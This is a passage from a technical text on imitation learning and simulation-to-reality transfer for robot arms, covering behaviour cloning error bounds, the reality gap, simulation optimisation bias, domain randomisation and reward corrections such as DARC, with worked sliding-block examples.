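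The cost therefore grows linearly with $T$ if $u$ stays small as attempts get longer, that is, if the expert could correct a mistake within a few steps, as with a turned block. If the block falls off the table and the arm cannot pick it up, one wrong push may make all the remaining steps fail, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. With 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the bound is 2 for $u = 2$ and 100 for $u = 100$.

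DAgger also has to make $\epsilon'$ small, which is harder than making $\epsilon$ small. The theorem guarantees that, after a number of rounds that grows roughly as $uT$, some policy in the sequence has an error close to that of the best available policy on all the states collected. If the network is too simple to handle both straight and turned blocks, even the best available policy will err often. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier approaches in both games. The planner is a convenient expert because it can label any number of states without human effort.

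### When cloning avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but in practice an engineer chooses the number of demonstrations, and the error rate depends on that choice. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how many demonstrations a learner needs as attempts get longer, and found that it often needs far fewer than the quadratic bound suggests.

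A simple case shows the reason. Suppose the learner chooses from $|\Pi|$ deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. For any candidate, let $q$ be the fraction of the expert's attempts in which it would disagree with the expert *at least once*. It agrees with all of $n$ recorded attempts with probability $(1-q)^n$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the recordings has

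$$q \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, a policy that fits the recordings loses at most $Rq$, a bound that doesn't include the attempt's length. With a thousand candidate policies and a thousand recordings, $q$ is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whether an attempt lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The learner in the table, by contrast, errs at 1 per cent of *steps*, so it disagrees with the expert at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step attempts. A policy with this error rate would match the expert throughout ten recorded attempts only about once in 23,000 tries. A learner that ends up with such a policy must have very few recordings, a very large set of policies to choose from, or no policy that matches the expert's. The quadratic bound still holds for this learner, but more demonstrations may make such a learner unlikely.

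Foster and colleagues extend the result to learners whose candidate policies choose actions at random. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. The sum of this loss over an attempt's steps depends only on the probability the policy gives to the whole recorded sequence of actions, so they can treat each attempt as one observation. For a deterministic expert, the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

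This bound does not depend on $T$ if $R$ and $|\Pi|$ don't. $R$ is 1 however long the attempt when the only reward is 1 for reaching the square, but if every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows linearly with $T$. Both results assume that the same network acts at every step. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $T$, so with step-by-step rewards the number of demonstrations needed again grows quadratically.

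The expert must also be deterministic, because an expert who sometimes chooses at random can require a number of demonstrations that grows as $T^2$ under step-by-step rewards. The candidates must include the expert's policy or one very close to it. If the best candidate errs on a fixed share of the expert's states, standard behaviour cloning can again lose an amount that grows with $RT$. This last condition seems the most doubtful for a robot, since a person may react to things that the camera does not show.

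The experiments met this condition by design, since the expert was a network and the learner had the same architecture. In a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's loss relative to the expert did not grow significantly with the length of the attempt, after the researchers scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total about constant. The loss did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert, because longer bracket sequences needed a more complex network, as measured by the size of its weights.

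They also show that, under the same assumptions, no method that queries the expert can beat this version of cloning for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to correct. This weakens the usual case for DAgger but doesn't remove it. In one of their constructed problems, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but a poor first action is easy to correct. A learner with only recordings must imitate that rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a handful of attempts. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles the arm's task, where straightening a turned block may be easier than never turning it.

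### When actions are continuous

The argument about $q$ counts disagreements, which works for moves in a board game. But a motor command is a real number, and a learner estimating it will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, from $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can estimate a function that changes at a limited rate to within an error of about $1/n$ and still, with probability one, fail to match it exactly. Then $q$ is 1 and the bound is useless. The quadratic bound is also useless, because $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound becomes $T^2$, which exceeds the largest possible loss in one attempt. The actual loss depends on whether a small difference in one command leads to a larger difference later.

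The error can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$, even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic and reacts smoothly to the state. They construct a family of such problems in which any learner restricted to similarly smooth policies can suffer an error in use at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For $T = 100$, $1.05^T$ is about 130. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help.

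A version of their construction, with numbers filled in, shows how this happens. Suppose the block can move off course forwards or sideways, and the demonstrations contain only forward errors. Let $y_t$ be the sideways error at step $t$, and let $a$ be the strength of the learner's reaction to it. Once the learner has copied the expert's reaction to forward errors, the recordings are consistent with two different arms:

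$$\text{arm A: } y_{t+1} = (1.2 + a)\,y_t, \qquad \text{arm B: } y_{t+1} = (a - 0.95)\,y_t.$$

The expert on arm A uses $a = -1.2$ and the expert on arm B uses $a = 0.95$. Each removes a sideways error in a single step, but the recordings contain no such errors, so the learner has to guess which value to use. A wrong guess multiplies the size of the error by 2.15 at every step. The safest compromise is $a = -0.125$, which multiplies it by 1.075 on either arm. Even with this compromise, an error of one millimetre grows to about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

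Either arm would be stable without control. On arm A, forward and sideways errors interact, which damps both. The expert's reaction to forward errors cancels part of this interaction, and a learner who copies that reaction loses the damping too. In a simulation of the construction, random commands eventually did better than every learned policy. As training went on, the cloned policy's error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in use.

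These are worst cases. The walker that Foster and colleagues trained also had continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with the length of the attempt. The lower bound shows that stable dynamics and a simple expert do not guarantee safety, but it does not show that most robots behave this way. The bound also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. An engineer who knew which arm it was could rule out the values of $a$ that make it unstable.

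### Executing several actions at once

The lower bound applies to policies that react smoothly to the present state, which suggests using a policy that doesn't. On the two arms, the learner could alternate between $a = -1.2$ and $a = 0.95$. One of these cancels the sideways error, so the error grows by a factor of at most 2.15 and is gone after two steps.

Robotics already uses a more practical departure, *action chunking*, in which the network predicts several commands and the arm carries them all out before the policy receives a new camera image. Simchowitz and colleagues tried chunks of four and eight actions with a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning even without chunks, and with chunks the error did not grow exponentially. Engineers usually choose diffusion policies because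 they can represent several ways of doing a task, but here the expert had only one. The researchers attribute the benefit of chunking to the system's stability. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to its earlier errors, so it can't amplify them, and the system's natural damping has time to reduce them.

This explanation also implies that if errors grow when nobody controls the system, as in balancing a pole, a policy that ignores the camera for eight steps may let a small error become a large one. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that learns only from expert recordings avoids exponential error growth, whatever kind of policy it produces.

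Better data can limit how fast errors grow, even when changing the policy can't. If the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, and the expert's control keeps the system stable, ordinary behaviour cloning of a smooth policy has an error in use that grows only about linearly with $T$. Adding random noise to the expert's commands can produce this spread. On the two arms, a few demonstrations in which the block drifts sideways and the expert corrects it would show which arm it was. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies for continuous control, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth. Unlike DAgger, noisy demonstrations keep the expert in control the whole time and don't require anyone to label a half-trained policy's mistakes, but the expert must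 be able to cope with the noise safely.

A learner could also stop before its errors matter. *Learning When to Stop* keeps a small set of other policies that fit the demonstrations equally well and halts at the first state where one of them disagrees with the learner. With the two arms, this would happen as soon as the block drifted sideways. The dynamics can differ from those in the demonstrations, but the method needs recordings of the expert's states, without actions, under the new dynamics. For deterministic policies, its guarantee on the cost incurred before stopping does not worsen with the length of the attempt, provided the total cost is bounded. The analysis assigns no cost to stopping, and the guarantee against stopping too often covers only the original environment. The method therefore suits a car that can pull over better than an arm that has to deliver the block.

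The same feedback occurs when an engineer trains an agent on a simulator, a learned model or a video instead of the deployment process. On hardware, a simulator-trained policy may push the block further than it would in simulation, into positions that were rare in training. In a learned dynamics model, each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so one error can lead to states outside the model's training data before any real arm has moved. A robot that learns from a video of a person can drift into positions that no frame shows, and it cannot query the person about what to do next.

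## What differs between a simulator and a physical robot

An arm that learns by trial and error may need millions of pushes, and most of the early ones will be bad. In a simulator, bad pushes do little harm and take little time. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports that simulators can run orders of magnitude faster than real time and give an agent decades of experience in days. Modern simulators also run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026). After each attempt the program can put the block back at once, whereas on the real table somebody has to do it.

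Any error in the simulator's friction coefficient, camera model or time step affects every simulated push, so the simulator's settings fix the resulting shift in advance. Resets also contribute to the shift, because a program can start an attempt with the block already sliding at a chosen speed. Nobody could do this reliably by hand, so the policy may train from starting states that never occur with the physical robot.

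### From a name to a definition

Roboticists call this mismatch the *reality gap*. The term goes back at least to *Noise and the reality gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995), which describes experiments with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The researchers built a simulation from measurements of the robot, used artificial evolution to develop small neural networks that steered the simulated robot, and then ran the networks on the real one. Some simulations had no noise in the sensors and motors, some had the measured amount, and some had twice as much.

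In the simulation without noise, one network circled the room indefinitely by always turning exactly 90 degrees. It could not detect objects on one side, which did no harm while its path never varied. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the path and hit things. A network built to steer towards a lamp failed because its simulation had too much noise. It drove forward only when both light sensors gave strong enough readings at the same time. With doubled noise, random fluctuations produced such readings often enough to keep the simulated robot moving forward. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the robot jittered from side to side and made little progress.

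For obstacle avoidance, Jakobi and colleagues rated the match between simulated and real behaviour at 8.0 out of 10 when the simulator used the measured level of noise, 6.2 when it used none and 6.8 when it used double. These averages are rough because the match was judged by eye and each group had only five networks. The two failures are better evidence, because in each case the researchers could identify which detail of the simulation the network depended on.

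Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in one policy's return between them. Write $\hat P$ and $\hat p$ for the simulated dynamics and observation mechanism, and $P$ and $p$ for the real ones. The two main parts of the reality gap are then

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right], \qquad G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(\hat p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right],$$

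where $D$ is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The *dynamics gap* $G_{\text{dyn}}$ compares what follows the same action in the same state. The *perception gap* $G_{\text{perc}}$ compares what the sensors report in the same state. The performance gap of a policy $\pi$ is

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

The averages in the reality gap cover situations that the real robot encounters, and those situations depend on the policy controlling it. The definition doesn't specify that policy, so two engineers with the same simulator and the same arm could report different dynamics gaps.

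Taking the absolute value of the performance gap hides whether the simulator was too optimistic or too pessimistic. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* keeps the sign, which is more informative because a policy that does worse on the robot than expected is usually the bigger problem. Neither version measures how good the policy is. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the performance gap, but a policy that never moves the arm has a gap of zero because it gets no reward in simulation or on the robot.

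### A block that slides too far

Suppose the arm has to launch the block so that it slides 1 metre and stops on the painted square. Friction slows a sliding block at the rate $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A block launched at speed $v$ therefore travels

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

The simulated table has $\mu = 0.5$, so training settles on a launch speed of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 9.81 \times 1} \approx 3.13$ m/s. The real table has $\mu = 0.4$, and the same launch sends the block 1.25 m. Sliding it 1 m on the real table requires 2.80 m/s.

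After one policy step, a tenth of a second, the simulated and real blocks are only about 5 mm apart, so comparing single steps would make the simulator look quite accurate. The error grows to 25 cm because the simulated friction is too high throughout the slide and the arm cannot correct the block's path after letting go.

The effect on the return depends on the size of the square. If the reward is 1 for stopping within 10 cm of the centre and 0 otherwise, the performance gap is 1, the largest possible. If the square extends 30 cm in each direction, the gap is 0 with the same physics. A small reality gap can also cause a large performance gap when the policy works near a threshold. With the 10 cm limit, a real coefficient of 0.46 would leave no performance gap, while 0.45 would produce a gap of 1.

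Now suppose the arm keeps its gripper on the block, pushes slowly, and stops when the camera shows the block on the square. Lower friction changes the force the arm needs but hardly changes where the block ends up, so the performance gap is close to zero. It would probably stay small even if the real coefficient were 0.2.

A simulator's accuracy also depends on the policy for legged robots. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods based on the hypothesis that simulators are accurate for static gaits and inaccurate for highly dynamic ones. Where a simulator is accurate therefore matters more than its average accuracy. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a similar result, in which a learned dynamics model that was accurate near high-return behaviour led to better control than one with uniform accuracy.

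### Where the differences come from

A wrong parameter, like the friction coefficient above, makes a robot overshoot or undershoot. The simulator's equations may be right, but somebody has to supply the masses, inertias and friction coefficients. Some of these are hard to measure and change with wear and temperature.

Simulators use approximate equations for contact. Real surfaces deform under pressure, friction varies with sliding speed, and a contact can alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators typically use simpler models, such as contact at single points or a spring between touching bodies. So a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the physical robot.

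Most simulators also model the robot and the objects as perfectly rigid. Real arms bend and vibrate under load, and their joints have backlash, which is free play between the gear teeth. The gripper can therefore be slightly away from the position the joint angles imply. A policy that has only pushed rigid blocks may also behave unexpectedly with a soft object such as a sponge.

Real motors lag behind their commands and may not respond to very small ones. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter or limit commands in ways that the engineer cannot inspect. As a result, the robot's movements may be late, jerky or unstable, especially at high speed. On a battery-powered robot, the voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, which reduces the available torque, an effect that simulators rarely model. The robot may then fall short of the commanded motion during rapid acceleration, when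 it needs torque most.

Delays also matter most when the robot is moving fast. If the gripper releases the block 20 milliseconds late while moving at 3.13 m/s, it carries the block about 6 cm too far. Lost messages between the robot's computers can have a larger effect, because engineers often program a robot to slow to a safe stop when messages stop arriving. Simulators almost never include this fallback, so the policy has not learned to cope with it.

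A simulator with the right physics and parameters can still be wrong because it computes motion in discrete time steps. Euler's method, the simplest, moves the block at its current speed until the next step and only then slows it down. With steps of a tenth of a second, the block launched at 3.13 m/s slides 1.16 m in simulation instead of 1 m. A policy trained in this simulation would launch the block too slowly, and on a real table with the same friction the block would stop about 15 cm short. Steps of a hundredth of a second reduce the error to less than 2 cm but need ten times as many calculations. Jakobi and colleagues updated their simulation every tenth of a second and acknowledged that this was coarse.

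Cameras and other sensors produce the perception gap. Many fast simulators render images as if through an ideal pinhole, without lens flare, colour fringes or the distortion that appears when a camera records the rows of an image at slightly different times. Real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, and their errors depend on distance and surface. Simulators often replace these effects with independent random noise of a fixed size. A policy can average out such noise over several readings, but it can't average out a real error that persists from one reading to the next.

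The success criterion can also differ, and may count a failure as a success. A simulator records exact positions and contacts, so researchers can define success by a numerical threshold. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a large collection of simulated household tasks, counts an object as picked up once the robot has lifted it 1 cm, and a drawer as opened once it is 15 per cent open. These thresholds are convenient for comparing policies, but a person who wanted the object would consider it a failure if the robot lifted it 1 cm and then dropped it.

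### Why training makes the gap worse

Training selects for high scores, so it favours any behaviour that scores well because of a simulator error. A policy chosen at random would seldom benefit from these errors.

Kadian and colleagues documented this in agents trained to navigate buildings in a simulator called Habitat. An agent that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it instead of stopping. Heavily trained agents learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest path a robot could follow. The researchers scanned a real laboratory, built a copy of it in Habitat, and ran nine navigation models in both places. The real robot, a LoCoBot, stops when it touches a wall, so the shortcut did not work. When the researchers ranked the models by a score that combines success with path length, nine of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality.

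A toy calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose a simulator scores 99 per cent of policies exactly and overrates the other 1 per cent by 0.5, enough to rank them above all the rest. A policy picked at random has an expected performance gap of 0.005. If an optimiser tries 500 random policies and keeps the one with the highest simulator score, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of choosing an overrated policy, with a gap of 0.5.

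Training gives over-optimistic scores even without such an obvious fault. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect simulation optimisation bias. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average return over $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and let $J(\pi)$ be its average over all the parameter values that the real system might have. Then

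$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The optimiser fits the policy to the sampled simulators, so the best score in them is, on average, at least as high as any policy can achieve over the whole range. This is true even if the parameter errors average out to zero.

For the sliding block, suppose the friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and the block must stop within 10 cm of the 1 m mark. No launch speed works on both tables, so the best possible average return is 0.5. An engineer who trains on one sampled table can find a speed that always succeeds there, giving a return of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The bias falls to 0.25 with two sampled tables and about 0.12 with ten, which is one reason to train over many simulators. This assumes that the real table comes from the same range as the simulated ones. More samples do not help with a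 fault that all the simulators share, such as sliding along walls.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

An engineer can check how closely a simulator matches a real robot using only a recording of the robot. The engineer replays the recorded actions in the simulator and averages the squared distance between the simulated and real states over all steps. Aljalbout and colleagues call this average the *offline replay error*. It covers only the actions in the recording, so it may miss errors that a new policy would encounter.

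Engineers also often want to know whether the policy that does best in simulation will do best on the robot. To test this, Kadian and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation $r$ between the simulated and real scores of their nine models. A value of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are a poor guide to the real ones. For success rates, $r$ was 0.18, but a few changes to the simulator's settings raised it to 0.844. They chose the settings to maximise this correlation, so it might be lower for a new set of models.

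The correlation $r$ can be high even when the performance gap is large. If every simulated score were exactly half the real one, $r$ would still be 1. Correlation also doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, so recent studies often add the *mean maximum rank violation*, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains in detail. A policy's maximum rank violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and the measure is the average over all policies. If three policies have success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the robot and the simulator swaps the last two, their violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average is about 0.07.

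The broadest recent comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), tested three simulated benchmarks against a real robot on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. It evaluated five vision-language-action models, which are policies that choose motor commands from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects, and averaged the results over these kinds of change.

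| Simulated benchmark | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (no changes of object) | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after brief training of the policies on its data | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.015 |

These averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but when the lighting and image quality changed, its ranking had no correlation with the real one. Some of this may be chance, because with five real attempts per task, a policy's score for one kind of change rests on at most 45 attempts. That gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so two similar policies could easily swap places. The last row suggests that part of the mismatch arose because the policies were unfamiliar with the simulator. According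 to the study, too much of this training can make the policies fit fixed movements and hide how well they generalise.

Simulations built to match a particular real scene often predict real results better. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results over three tasks and four kinds of policy. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and a general benchmark, but 0.895 when the simulation matched the real set-up.

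Studies often pool results from several tasks, which can inflate the correlation. Suppose two policies score 0.9 and 0.8 in simulation on an easy task, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. On the robot they score 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.1 and 0.2. The simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.96 because both policies score much higher on the easy task, in simulation and on the robot. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of method and task because rankings of only four methods on a single task are unstable. It also reports the rank violation for individual tasks, which would reveal this kind of error.

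Simulated scores can also be too low. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in a reconstructed scene were, with one exception, 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, although the simulation preserved the comparison between policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found the same pattern for eight policies, using a learned video model instead of a physics engine. This looks like the opposite of simulation optimisation bias, probably because these policies had not trained in the simulators that scored them, so they could not learn to exploit the simulators' errors and their scores were mostly lowered by unfamiliar images and physics. If so, a high correlation between simulated and real scores for such policies is weak evidence that the simulator would correctly rank policies trained inside it.

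## Preparing a simulated policy for hardware

An engineer who knows that the simulated table differs from the real one, but not by how much, can change the policy's training problem. The policy can train on many different simulated tables, on a simulator fitted to the real table, or under a reward that discourages behaviour the real arm cannot reproduce. It can also continue training on the real arm. Each option relies on different assumptions about the robot.

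### Training over many simulators

In *domain randomisation*, a program draws new simulator parameters $\xi$ at the start of each attempt, such as the friction coefficient, the block's mass or the table's colour. The policy does not observe $\xi$. If $p$ is the distribution of parameters and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

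instead of the best return in a single simulator.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces domain randomization to experiments in 1995 that added random noise to simulated sensors and motors, and rejects the common belief that it began with deep learning. Recent methods differ mainly in that they change the simulator's parameters directly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 cm, which was good enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter. The network did not choose actions, so the result provides little evidence about errors that compound as a policy acts.

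OpenAI applied domain randomisation to control by training a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate objects, with random friction and object appearance. A later version, automatic domain randomisation, widened the ranges of these random values as the policy became more successful, as Aljalbout and colleagues recount. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* reports that starting with very wide ranges can make training diverge. Automatic widening avoids this, but it depends on success in simulation, so it doesn't bring the ranges closer to the real robot.

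Tobin and colleagues argue that, with enough variety in training, the real world may be just one more variation to the network. For a policy, this argument assumes that the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones and that a policy with a good average return also does well on that particular robot.

The first premise fails if no parameter setting reproduces the real system. For example, a simulator that treats every object as rigid can't reproduce the behaviour of a sponge at any friction coefficient. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* assumes a mismatch of this kind and says randomisation is unlikely to help. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator first and randomise around the calibrated values, which makes the premise more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

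The sliding block shows how the second premise can fail. The arm has to launch the block so that it stops within 10 cm of a mark 1 m away. The engineer's best guess for the friction coefficient is 0.5, and training draws it uniformly from 0.35 to 0.65. The real value, 0.4, is inside that range. Any fixed launch speed works only for a narrow band of coefficients, and the band is widest at the rough end of the range. Training therefore settles on 3.39 m/s, which succeeds on the roughest 39 per cent of simulated tables and fails on the rest. On the real table, this policy slides the block 1.46 m, so randomisation has made the miss worse than training only on a coefficient of 0.5, which gave 1.25 m.

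A wider range is more likely to include the real table, but the policy must then handle more tables. If the coefficient varies from 0.2 to 0.8, the best fixed speed succeeds on only 24 per cent of the tables.

### Why memory helps

Suppose the arm gives the block a test push at 1 m/s before the main launch. The block slides 12.7 cm on the real table, whereas it would slide 10.2 cm if the friction coefficient were 0.5. A policy that stores the block's starting position can infer the friction from this distance and choose the second launch speed accordingly. Even with a camera measurement error of up to 5 mm in the test distance, the block stops within about 7 cm of the mark on every table in the original range. The test push therefore raises the success rate from 39 to 100 per cent with the same distribution of simulators.

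Training in a single simulator would give the policy no incentive to learn the test push, because the result would always be the same. Randomisation makes the test informative, but only a policy with memory can use the result. A policy that keeps the gripper on the block and observes the mark gets a similar benefit from feedback, without estimating the friction.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and generalised better to the real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason. It measures how far a policy's real return falls short of the best possible return on the real robot, which is different from the performance gap.

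If an attempt has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the shortfall can be as large as $H$. Suppose the real robot matches one of finitely many simulators, and any two of them produce clearly different outcomes for at least one state and action. Then the shortfall of the best policy with memory grows only as $\log^3 H$, because the policy can identify the robot early and act well afterwards. If the simulators don't differ this clearly, or if they form an infinite but sufficiently smooth family, the shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, so making an attempt four times as long roughly doubles it.

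These bounds also require that the robot can reach any state from any other within a limited expected number of steps. Without this condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. For example, if the test push sends the block off the table, the policy learns the friction too late to use it.

### Preparing for the worst table

*Robust optimisation* replaces the average with a minimum:

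$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \; J_\xi(\pi).$$

The engineer now only has to specify a set $\Xi$ of possible robots, not how likely each one is. If the real robot is in the set, its return will be at least the worst-case value.

With a reward for stopping within 10 cm of the mark, this worst-case objective can't distinguish between fixed launch speeds, because every speed fails on some table and so has a worst-case return of 0. Penalizing the distance from the mark instead makes the objective informative. For coefficients from 0.35 to 0.65, the robust choice is 2.99 m/s, which misses by 30 cm at worst and 15.7 cm on average. The speed with the smallest average miss is off by 36 cm at worst and 15.4 cm on average, so the robust choice reduces the worst miss by 6 cm and adds only 0.3 cm to the average.

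The loss in performance rises sharply if the set includes an implausible case. Adding one almost frictionless table, with a coefficient of 0.05, lowers the robust speed to 1.35 m/s, and the block would then stop after 23 cm on the real table. Such a table would have little effect on domain randomisation if the program drew it rarely, but robust optimisation gives it full influence however unlikely it is. This is the clearest way that a wide range makes a policy overcautious.

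An exact minimum is hard to compute for a complicated robot. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to train a second agent to destabilise the first by applying disturbances. This prepares the first agent's policy for the disturbances that the second can produce, but these may not resemble the simulator's actual errors.

### Measuring the robot

*System identification* adjusts the simulator's parameters until the offline replay error on recordings from the real robot is small. Randomisation can then cover the smaller range of values that remains plausible.

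This works if the simulator's equations are right and the recordings distinguish between the possible parameters. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that when a robot pushes a block, either greater mass or greater friction can explain the same resistance. A 0.5 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 0.4 kg block with a coefficient of 0.5 both need a force of 1.96 N to keep moving at constant speed. Letting the block slide freely would distinguish the two cases, because the sliding distance depends on friction but not on mass. A simulator can therefore match a recording perfectly and still mispredict a different movement.

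If the equations themselves are wrong, a *residual model* can learn to correct the simulator's output from the difference between simulated and real motion. Researchers have used such models for contact, soft robot arms and the air flow around fast drones. The correction's accuracy depends on which states the recordings of real motion cover, and a new policy may reach states where the residual model has to extrapolate.

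A policy can also estimate the dynamics while it acts, which helps when the same robot must handle different objects. In rapid motor adaptation, for example, an encoder trained with information available only in simulation summarises the dynamics, and the policy uses the summary to adjust its actions.

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested several estimators of this kind on a task similar to the block task, in which a Franka arm pushed a box to within 3 cm of a target. Training in simulation covered 400 combinations of mass and friction, and a harder version also varied the box's centre of mass. The real tests used three surfaces and four boxes, with 60 attempts per trained policy and three training runs per method. The ordinary randomised policy received only the current positions and its last command, while the others also received an estimate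 computed from recent transitions.

| How training shapes the estimate | Real success, fixed centre of mass | Simulated success, varied centre of mass | Real success, varied centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate, ordinary randomisation | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Match the true parameters | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Predict the next state | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Improve the policy's own objective | 78% | 59% | 31% |

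Predicting the next state gave the highest average success on the robot in the harder version. Estimating the true parameters made little difference, perhaps because several combinations of mass, friction and balance produce nearly the same motion. An estimator that only predicts the motion does not need to tell them apart. The last method's average is misleading, since one of its three runs failed to learn even in simulation, while its best run had the highest success on the robot of any run, 63 per cent. With only three runs per method, the ranking is uncertain. Even with the best estimator, success in the harder version fell from 78 per cent in simulation to 48 per cent on the robot.

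### Penalising behaviour that works only in the simulator

Instead of changing the simulator, the engineer can change the reward. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, call their version DARC, for Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers. With $P$ for the real dynamics and $\hat P$ for the simulated ones, each transition in the simulator earns an extra

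$$\Delta r(s,a,s') = \log P(s' \mid s,a) - \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a).$$

This is the negative logarithm of the step's dynamics ratio $g_t$, so its sum over an attempt is the negative logarithm of the trajectory ratio's dynamics factor. A transition that is common in simulation but rare on the robot incurs a penalty.

The correction can be positive for a single transition, but its average over the simulator's outcomes is never positive, so the agent tends to avoid actions whose results differ between the simulated and real tables. In the earlier toy problem, a gentle push keeps contact with probability 0.945 in the simulator and 0.9 on the real table. The correction is then −0.05 for keeping contact and +0.60 for a slip. Because slips are rare in the simulator, the average correction is −0.013.

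Because $P$ is unknown, DARC estimates the correction using two classifiers and a small number of transitions from the real system. One classifier uses the state, action and next state to estimate the probability that a transition came from the real system. The other estimates the same probability from the state and action alone. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's removes any difference in how often the simulated and real data contain that state and action, leaving only the difference in dynamics. If the first classifier puts the probability at 20 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, the correction is $\log(0.2/0.8) - \log(0.5/0.5) \approx -1.39$.

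DARC would probably favour pushing the block slowly over launching it, because the simulated and real results agree only for slow pushing. This is sensible if the arm can reach the mark. If it can't, the arm has to launch the block, and DARC's penalty discourages launching without teaching the policy the right speed.

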